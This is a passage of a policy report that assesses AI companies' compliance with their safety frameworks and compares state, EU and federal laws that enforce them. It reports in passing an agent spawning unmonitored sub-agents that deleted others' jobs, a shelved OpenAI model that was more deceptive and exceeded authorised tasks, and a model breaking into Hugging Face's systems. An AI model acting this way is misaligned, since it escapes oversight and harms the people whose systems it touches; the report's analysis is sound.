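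Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the test. In its first Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR reviewed that conclusion in May and agreed with it, mostly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. But it found that Anthropic's evidence did not support the conclusion. Opus 4.6 had done too well on most of the tests of its ability to work alone for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR criticised the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

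Anthropic next applied the threshold in its August Risk Report, which covered its models as of 15 July. Version 3.4, which made the threshold harder to reach, had taken effect a week earlier. An assessor has to judge this finding against version 3.4, but should also ask whether Anthropic had already reached the earlier, easier threshold in June.

Anthropic said it had not crossed the threshold. It was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. It had built a harder test, CoBench, from problems its staff had solved. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, an unreleased system called Model 2 found the cause of 62.8% of the problems, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5, the strongest released model. Anthropic thought a model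 that could replace its research staff would score about 85%.

Anthropic wrote that its indicators suggested progress had accelerated by "less than a factor of 2". It believed that the speed-up in 2025 had come mainly from causes other than AI, but that AI had become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. It also called the threshold a potential early warning. It most feared a gain of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold in a year, compared with 81-fold in the policy's example.

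### What METR found

METR published two documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR thought the public version of the August report understated the acceleration. METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

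A factor of 1.97 is less than 2, but the policy covers what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes. A company that measured 1.97 and believed AI was helping to keep the trend going would need a good reason not to expect 2. Anthropic could have had one, for instance if progress without AI would also have sped up. But the public version of the report omitted the figure, so readers couldn't ask for the reason. The August finding is the weakest step in this sequence and should be labeled "impossible to tell".

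METR's other document was its own estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, and took no payment. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined staffing, the growth of computing power, and test scores for released and unreleased models.

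METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate, which excluded the newest of the unreleased models, was about 1.7.

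Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. With the 9-fold baseline from Anthropic's footnote, 1.3 would mean a 17-fold yearly gain and 3 a 729-fold gain.

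*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the findings may not apply to messier work.

People who read the same numbers disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that it had. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report.

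If progress is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old rate. The actual pace would then be only about 1.6 times what Anthropic could have expected without AI, and the policy requires a doubling on that comparison too. The 80% is a guess, so this rough calculation doesn't refute Cotra, but it does show that "about twice as fast" isn't enough by itself to settle the question.

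### The statement of 10 November

In a filing for its planned sale of shares to the public, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant paragraph. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened in the past and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had determined the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

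One day earlier, Anthropic had said in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. This is compatible with the later statement, which concerns where Anthropic's research is heading rather than a single model.

The policy explicitly allows Anthropic to rely on expectations, so the determination itself counts as "followed". METR's estimate and the upward trend make the expectation reasonable. Anthropic also deserves credit for not waiting for a measurement above 2, which might have taken months and still been open to dispute.

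Outsiders can't check much more than that. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic had also stopped METR from publishing some of the evidence, including its forecasts for future models. It seems to have made the decision between 2 and 10 November, since in the earlier filing it still said that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

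### What Anthropic then had to do

The policy lists several measures for this threshold. In August, Anthropic said it planned to complete them by the time its models reached it, so 10 November is a fair date to check them.

| Measure | What is known | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal testers find jailbreaks better than the participants in Anthropic's bounty programmes do | Anthropic reported meeting this goal on 6 October | Followed |
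| Complete ambitious "moonshot" security projects | Anthropic had launched them by April and set new goals for continuing them | Impossible to tell |
| Log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for problems | In August, monitoring still missed some employees and some use of very sensitive computing clusters | Unfinished in August, impossible to tell for November |
| Systematically assess the models' behaviour, including by studying their internal workings | Anthropic already did such assessments, but the policy doesn't say how thorough they must be | Impossible to tell |
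| Report on all of this, with outside review | The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027 | Not yet due |

The August report describes a case in which the gap in monitoring mattered. An employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which ran without monitoring or permission checks. Staff noticed only because the agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. Mowshowitz judged in August that Anthropic was not close to completing all of its planned measures, and that completing them would not be enough.

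If Anthropic did not finish the measures by 10 November, it fell short of its own plan. It would be harder to call this a breach, because the measures seem to rest largely on its nonbinding Roadmap goals.

Anthropic's firmer duties, such as the compulsory outside review, apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed this threshold. In November it concluded that the threshold was met but attributed this to its overall progress and to models that did not exist yet. It could therefore state in its next report that no model covered there is highly capable, and skip the compulsory review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could still demand an outside review.

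Anthropic's promise to delay its work if it has a clear lead is easier to trigger, because it also applies when the company "will imminently develop" a highly capable model. In the filing, Anthropic said that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and that further reports would follow. By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

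The pause in general releases reported on 30 November may have been part of Anthropic's response. But the danger this threshold addresses comes from using models inside the company to build better ones, and a company can stop releasing models without slowing that work.

### The lapses Anthropic reported in 2024

In 2024, Anthropic finished tests three days late, a small breach of the deadline then in force. The six-month interval it adopted afterwards could not excuse the delay, and Anthropic didn't claim that it did.

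Anthropic reported three other lapses. In one, some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. This was probably more important than the delay, because a late test can still be accurate, but a weak one can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models, and it began tracking such gaps.

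Anthropic had also replaced the tasks in one test without first amending the policy, as the policy arguably required. It thought the new tasks were better, so this comes close to a departure with reasons, but it gave the reasons afterwards. Finally, the tests in one area were not designed to provide the policy's sixfold safety margin. Anthropic replied that nobody could yet predict such margins reliably. That is a good reason to change the rule, but Anthropic gave it only after failing to follow the rule.

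### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

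This costly decision is good evidence that safety tests can stop a release at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that the Preparedness Framework can, because the framework's thresholds concern dangerous capabilities, not a tendency to deceive people. OpenAI seems to have applied a standard that outsiders could not have used to predict the result. An assessor should therefore record the decision as more cautious than the published thresholds clearly required. If OpenAI added this standard to its new framework, the next such decision would be much easier to judge.

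### Late and disputed safety reports

Several disputes in 2025 concerned the documents that companies publish about a model's tests. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a model card about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Sixty British lawmakers later accused Google of breaking its promises from the Seoul summit. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers had examined the model. Whether Google broke its promises depends largely on whether letting the public use an "experimental" model counts as releasing it. For anyone worried about misuse, it should count, because the label doesn't change what people can do with the model.

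OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a safety report. It told TechCrunch that the model was not at the frontier and so did not need one. OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework the next day, so that version's promises did not yet apply to the release. In 2023, OpenAI had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models more powerful than those already available. Its answer to TechCrunch fits that wording fairly well, although OpenAI itself decided which of its models were at the frontier.

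xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later. In the meantime Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. This may well have been true, but outsiders had no results to examine while people were already using the model. The version in force matters here too. In July, xAI had published only a draft framework, which it said would apply to future models not yet in development. The delay was bad practice, but it is hard to call it a breach of that draft.

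In all three cases, the company's defence depended on the scope of a commitment, specifically what counts as a release, a frontier model or a covered system. Companies could prevent most of these arguments by promising to publish a report on the day anyone outside the company can first use a new model, and by listing any exceptions in advance.

### What a clean record can mean

An assessor may find no breaches because the company followed its framework, because the framework is worded so loosely that almost nothing would breach it, or because nobody outside the company could see the breaches.

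Hidden breaches can distort comparisons between companies. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 out of 100 companies break a commitment in a given year and outsiders discover a quarter of these cases. Ten companies then have a known breach and 90 have none, but 30 of those 90 also broke a commitment. A company that reports its own lapses will also look worse than one that says nothing about them.

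Sometimes even the company doesn't know that it has failed to apply a safeguard. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an error disclosed in the August Risk Report. For eleven months, Anthropic had not applied its biological weapons filters to conversations by outside contractors. According to Mowshowitz, the conversations were labeled for internal use and involved about 50,000 people. Until someone noticed the error, Anthropic would have appeared to be applying this safeguard fully.

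The error may not have breached the policy. Part of the period fell under version 2.2, and since 2024 the policy had allowed access controls and monitoring in place of the usual safeguards for internal use and for sufficiently trusted users. An assessor would need to know whether 50,000 contractors could count as trusted and whether anyone was monitoring them. In the same report, Anthropic also raised its February rating of biological weapons risk from "very low" to "low".

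In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release, protect their weights and report their limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about its behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The scores are now out of date because the companies have changed their practices and several have published new frameworks.

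The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. Some of them probably had reasonable security but had not described it publicly. A zero therefore means the researchers found no evidence that the company had kept its promise, not that the company had broken it. The researchers recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify.

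An assessor can treat a clean record the same way, by asking for evidence that each safeguard worked. For a filter, that might be a regular count of the traffic that did and did not pass through it. With such a count, Anthropic could have caught its contractor error in the first month. It could also publish the percentage that passed through the filter without telling attackers anything useful about how the filter works.

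## Laws that require companies to publish and follow a framework

Until recently, an AI company that broke its own safety framework risked little more than bad publicity. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025), and the state can now fine a large developer for failing to follow the framework it wrote. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The European Union instead imposes safety duties on developers directly and treats their frameworks mainly as a way to show compliance.

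### The three state laws

SB 53's central provision requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its most advanced models (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The words "comply with" legally require the developer to follow the framework it wrote. California also lists a failure to comply as a separate violation, so the Attorney General doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed.

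The duty covers companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Their frameworks must describe how they approach ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, release decisions, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. California does not require the thresholds to be low or the safeguards to be strong. A company could also cover the required topic of outside testers, for example, by explaining that it rarely uses them.

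Companies must also publish a report with each new model that summarises the risk assessments they carried out under the framework and their findings. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they are following the framework. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without supervision, or escaping human control.

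New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which legislators rewrote to match California's before it took effect. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended act applies to the same companies as California's from 1 January 2027. Unlike California's law, it explicitly requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles the ten topics. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules and demand further disclosures. But the rewrite cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a company at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a repeat violation $3 million instead of $30 million.

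Illinois's governor signed the third law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither of the other states does. Parts of the law take effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to follow a framework and have an audit start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*).

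The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, specifies how the audit works. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, which include following the framework. The company then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions. Anthropic's voluntary reviews of its own procedures have no such publication rule.

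### How the European Union differs

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A developer that fails to do so breaks the law, whatever it promised in its framework.

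The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Companies that sign it write a framework, send it to the EU's AI Office, define the level of risk they would accept, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They only have to publish a summary, and only if that would help reduce risk.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, concludes that EU rules cover more models and more kinds of risk and harm than any current US state law. For example, EU rules cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which the state laws leave out.

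| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What they publish | Framework and a report on each new model | Same | Same, plus the audit report | Summaries where needed, if they signed the Code |
| Minimum standard | Ten topics | Ten topics, "in detail" | Ten topics | Safety duties in the Act itself |
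| Is departing from the framework a violation? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| When it applies | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

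### One skipped evaluation under four laws

A hypothetical company with $10 billion in yearly revenue promises in its framework to run a laboratory trial before each major release to test whether the model helps novices make a biological weapon. In March 2028, when all four laws apply, the company releases a model without running the trial because waiting for the results would have taken two months.

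In California, a careful reader might notice that the trial is missing from the report published with the model, or an employee might tell the Attorney General. But no state official has a duty to inspect the company, so if the report is vague and the staff stay quiet, the breach could go unnoticed.

If the Attorney General finds out, the state has to sue and prove that the framework required the trial. The company could not defend itself by showing that it acted in good faith, because that exception covers only misleading statements. The largest fine for the skipped trial is $1 million, or 0.01% of the company's yearly revenue. Even for the smallest company the law covers, with revenue just above $500 million, the maximum fine would be only about 0.2% of yearly revenue.

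If a company that broke its framework also claimed to have followed it, the false statement would be a second violation, and the maximum penalty in California would rise to $2 million. In New York the maximum could reach $4 million if a court treated the false statement as a "subsequent" violation, but that reading is untested.

Illinois is the state most likely to discover the breach, because the auditor would compare the framework with the company's records. The model could already have been in use for most of a year by then. The possible fines in Illinois are the same as in New York. Together, the three states could fine the company $3 million for skipping the trial, or $10 million if it also lied about the trial in all three.

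The EU would ask whether the company had tested the model well enough. If its other tests were sufficient, it might face no EU penalty for skipping the trial, even though it broke its promise to run it. If they were not, and the company was at least negligent, the EU could fine it up to $300 million. The European Commission could also require the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, which might cost the company much more than the fine.

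If the model brings in a tenth of the company's revenue, a two-month delay would cost about $167 million in sales. The state fines would then be too small to change a purely financial decision, even if the company were certain to be caught. The full EU fine would change it only if the company thought the chance of paying it was above roughly 56%.

These sums don't include the harm a lawsuit could do by making internal emails public and giving the company a public record of having broken the law. That harm may matter more than $1 million to a company that sells to banks and governments. But the threat depends on the Attorney General being willing to sue, since nobody else can seek the penalty.

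### Complaints and investigations so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity, and its Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards on such models in case they acted deceptively or sabotaged safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

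OpenAI replied that the group had misread the clause, which it said required the extra safeguards only for a narrower set of High models. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI therefore explained its own unclear rule while announcing a release that depended on that explanation.

OpenAI's reading may still be what it always intended, and an explanation published on the day of the release is better than one invented later. But a court would have some reason to side with the critics. By its own terms, SB 53 is to be interpreted liberally to achieve its purposes, and courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. It is an open question whether they would read a safety framework the same way.

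A second case began after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) confirms that the state opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. Around the same time, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

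SB 53 may not be much help in this investigation. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the law did not cover the break-in, and its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, calls that a mistake. Most of the incidents the law lists as reportable involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The one exception is a model that deceives its own developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows much greater catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone can therefore fall outside the law's definition.

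However, the duty to follow the framework is separate from the duty to report incidents. If OpenAI's framework promised controls on internal models and OpenAI did not apply them, the Attorney General could still bring a case on that ground.

No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. The first one will show how the state counts violations and how it interprets unclear promises. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI policy in the rest of the country and abroad.

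### Protection for staff who report a breach

In the example of the skipped trial, California would depend heavily on somebody inside the company speaking up. SB 53 forbids companies from punishing "covered employees" for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation or a serious danger. An employee who sues over retaliation only has to show that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Courts can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues and make it pay the employee's legal fees.

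These strong protections cover only the small group of employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A biologist on the testing team would probably qualify, but a product engineer who saw that the trial never took place would not. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

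The engineer still has some protection. California already had a general law protecting employees who report illegal conduct, and SB 53 expressly preserves it for staff outside the covered group. Before 2026, a company that broke its framework was usually not breaking any law, so there was often nothing illegal to report. SB 53 made the breach illegal, which extended the older protection to many more people. Neither law clearly protects someone who goes to a newspaper.

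Illinois defines covered employees in the same way. Like California's SB 53, its law requires an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates to the person who complained, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes this as going beyond California's law. The version of the Illinois law that the senate passed has fewer remedies than SB 53 because it leaves out California's rules on proof and legal fees. New York's law does not protect staff, so they have to rely on general employment law.

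### Why the laws may reward vague promises

Two companies can take the same risk and face different legal consequences. Suppose one promises a trial with at least 100 participants before each release, while the other promises "appropriate" testing. If each then runs a trial with 60, only the first has broken California law, although the public was equally safe with either. The first company's lawyers will probably suggest deleting the number when they next review the framework.

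The Supreme Court majority in *Caceres* worried that enforcing voluntary rules would lead to weaker ones, and the state laws give AI companies an incentive to write weak rules. The laws offer some protection, because a company breaks the law if it has no framework or if its framework skips a required topic. New York could also argue that a framework full of words like "appropriate" does not describe anything "in detail". But a state that wants to punish vagueness has to persuade a judge that the wording is too vague, and none of the laws defines how much detail is enough.

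Legislators left out compulsory outside evaluation partly to get the laws passed. CSIS found that states rejected the strictest bills and adopted ones that mirrored what companies already did. The first version of the RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but legislators dropped the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar rule to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

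Some companies have responded by writing a second document. Anthropic first issued its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI has a 2026 Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework. A sceptic would expect a company to put its ambitious promises in the better-known document and its legally safest wording in the one a state can enforce.

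OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is vaguer about safeguards than the company's other document, which partly fits the suspicion that the aim is to avoid specific commitments. But it is clearer about the threshold for helping novices make weapons, which is odd if that is the aim.

There is also an innocent explanation, which is that OpenAI needs a text covering risks the Preparedness Framework leaves out. The laws provide good evidence for this. SB 53 applies to much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. EU rules also cover harmful manipulation, which is in OpenAI's governance document but not in the Preparedness Framework.

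Having a separate compliance document may protect the RSP, which contains public goals that Anthropic admits it might miss. If every sentence in the RSP could lead to a fine, Anthropic might stop publishing such goals, and outsiders would know less about its plans. Moving a promise into a compliance document can also make it more enforceable. Anthropic did this with its promise about security audits in February 2026, although it weakened the promise at the same time.

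On balance, the second documents show that companies want to separate their legal duties from their wider policies, but not that they have lowered their standards. To find out whether they have, someone would have to compare each promise in one document with its counterpart in the other.

That comparison is harder to make for Anthropic than it should be. Zhu found that the Frontier Compliance Framework has an itemised changelog covering four versions up to July 2026, but that the three earlier texts are no longer on the site that hosts the framework. Readers can see what Anthropic says it changed but cannot check whether that is accurate. This is hard to excuse, because a breach has to be judged by the version in force when it happened, and keeping old files online costs almost nothing.

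A company might also be wrong about which of its documents the law requires it to follow. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the RSP fits that description quite well. An Attorney General could argue that a company cannot choose which of two such documents counts. Even if that argument failed, the state could act against Anthropic for falsely announcing that it had followed the RSP, because the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

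A small amendment would help with most of this. States could require each company to identify its legal framework, list the promises in its other policies that it does not consider binding, and keep every old version online.

### Minimum standards and approval

Several proposals would go further. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. An expert quoted in Fortune (2026) thought stricter rules might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors. A bill in the New York State Senate concerns outside verifiers who would check whether a company follows its framework. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes a proposal for "speed limits" on AI development.

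Verification would make breaches easier to find, but if a promise is vague, an auditor can only report that the company kept it. Fixing this requires someone other than the company to decide what the promise must contain.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is the most detailed plan for such a law. It proposes a federal law for developers that train models with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Developers would still write their own frameworks, but a regulator would set minimum standards. The frameworks would have to cover five risks, including automated AI research and harmful manipulation. For each risk, a company would have to explain why its tests are good enough and state its thresholds in terms of test results or a model's behaviour.

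Government examiners would then check whether the company follows its framework and, separately, whether the framework is good enough. The state laws cover only the first check. Private auditors could eventually help with that check, but the government would always be the one to judge whether the framework is good enough.

ARI would also let the regulator replace outdated technical requirements, but not accept a lower margin of safety than before. This rule would have blocked some of the weakenings that Zhu counted. It could also make a mistake hard to correct. If the regulator set a margin too high because it misunderstood a danger, it would have to show that a cheaper safeguard was just as safe, which may be impossible without good measurements.

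Measurement is the plan's hardest problem. No company has published a convincing maximum for how often attackers may get past its safeguards, and a new regulator would start with less expertise than the companies. ARI proposes building the standards from the companies' own best practices, government testing and independent research. This is realistic because better versions of many provisions already exist in at least one company's framework.

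A law could instead require a regulator to approve each framework before it takes effect. An official could ask what "significantly" means and withhold approval until the company answered. Changes would need approval too, so a company could no longer rewrite a rule on its own in the week before it had to apply it. But the regulator would be negotiating with each company separately, and a company whose model caused harm could point out that the government had accepted its rules. Published standards are better on both counts because they apply to everyone and outsiders can criticise them in advance. A sensible law might set common minimum standards and have the regulator quickly review anything unusual.

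### Licensing and the federal restrictions of June 2026

Licensing would be the strictest approach, because a company would need permission for each powerful model and could not release one just because it judged that the model met the company's own rules. According to CSIS, OpenAI publicly supported licensing in 2023, but the idea later lost favour in Washington.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only limited access to its Mythos model after reports that the model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS writes that the White House then briefly considered requiring a government review before release. The White House's executive order in June only set up a voluntary scheme in which companies can let the government test models early.

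On 12 June, however, the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that the administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, and calls the result "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". By August, ARI wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI wants Congress to pass a law, so it has a reason to describe the current situation as lawless, but CSIS independently reports the directive.

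The federal restrictions stopped people from using a model within days or weeks, which no state law can do. California can fine a company after a release, but if a model really can break into most computer systems, stopping its use quickly matters more than a fine. The companies had not written their frameworks with such a sudden jump in capability in mind, so somebody had to make a decision that the frameworks did not cover.

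But the government's decision had the same defects as a company's decision under a vague framework. A company could not look up in advance which abilities would lead to a restriction, what safeguards would lift it, or how long it would last. In Kenneth Culp Davis's terms, nobody had confined or structured the discretion. Drawing the line at citizenship also suggests that the government was thinking mainly about foreign rivals, since an American criminal could misuse the same model.

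ARI's blueprint would keep an emergency power but limit it. Only named senior officials could order a company to stop, and the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of severe harm already happening or about to happen. Under those rules, the government would have had to defend the June directive before a judge within days to keep it in force.

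The evidence requirement could be too strict for the cases that matter most. A judge would probably have to let models in Karnofsky's "grey zone" go ahead, because nobody can show that they are safe or dangerous. ARI's ordinary rules partly deal with this by requiring a company to stop further development or deployment while it and the regulator disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. That puts the burden on the company, but it also lets the regulator delay almost any model by raising a doubt. Without a deadline for settling such disputes, the law would recreate the open-ended discretion it was meant to replace.

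Any federal law will also determine how much of the state laws remains in force. The Trump administration wants a light national standard that overrides them, and in December 2025 it created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. ARI would let states require more than the federal minimum, and argues that Congress should not override state laws unless it passes a strong federal one. If Congress overrides them with a weak law instead, the Illinois audit requirement could end before the first audit takes place in 2028.

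## Deception, securities and negligence law

The state AI safety laws leave penalties to attorneys general, but older, more general laws can also hold a company to a voluntary promise. Regulators can act against a company that misleads its customers, investors can sue one that misleads them, and injured people can sue one that was careless.

| | Deception | Securities | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
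| Who can act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), plus states and some customers under similar state laws | People who bought shares, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | People who suffered harm |
| What they must prove | A statement or practice likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices | A false or misleading statement that would matter to a reasonable investor | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and harm that resulted |
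| Usual remedy | An order to stop, with fines for breaking the order | Compensation for losses on the shares | Compensation for the harm |

Suppose an AI company releases a model without a filter that blocks help with cyberattacks, and a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The company's framework might have said "we will not release a model without this filter", or only "we aim to have this filter". The wording matters a lot for claims by the FTC and investors, and less for a claim by the hospital.

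### Deception and the precedent of privacy policies

Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money. It presumes that explicit claims matter to buyers. It also judges the overall impression, so a qualification in small print may not correct the impression left by a bold promise in the main text. The FTC would probably be skeptical of Anthropic's past use of a footnote to state an exception that applied if competitors were careless.

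Privacy policies are the closest precedent. American websites began posting them in the 1990s, when few laws required them, partly to show that regulation was unnecessary. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), by Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, describes what followed. Customers who sued for breach of contract mostly failed, because judges treated the policies as general statements or because the customers could not show a loss. The FTC did better by treating broken privacy promises as deception. Nearly all its cases ended in settlements, but companies used those settlements for guidance much as they would use court decisions. Over time the FTC also began to consider whether a company's data security was reasonable, not only whether the company had kept its promises.

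Twitter's case shows how a voluntary statement could become a binding duty. Twitter said in its privacy policy that it used "measures designed to protect your information from unauthorized access". In January 2009 a hacker ran a program that tried thousands of passwords until it found the one for an administrative account, a common dictionary word. Intruders then sent fake messages from several accounts, including a message from Barack Obama's account that offered a chance to win free petrol. A few months later another hacker got in after finding similar passwords in an employee's personal email.

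The FTC alleged that Twitter deceived its users because it lacked basic precautions, such as locking an account after repeated wrong guesses. Twitter settled without paying a fine. The final order, in 2011, barred it for 20 years from misleading users about security and required an independent security assessment every two years for ten years. Between 2013 and 2019, Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, but also used them to target advertising. Because Twitter was already under an order, the government could seek a fine, and Twitter paid $150 million in 2022.

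A company usually pays much less for a first deception. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not use the power it had long relied on to go straight to court and recover customers' money, which left it with slower routes. The FTC's orders must also be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to set up a "reasonable" security programme because the order did not specify what the laboratory had to do. An order requiring an AI company to have "appropriate" safeguards could fail for the same reason.

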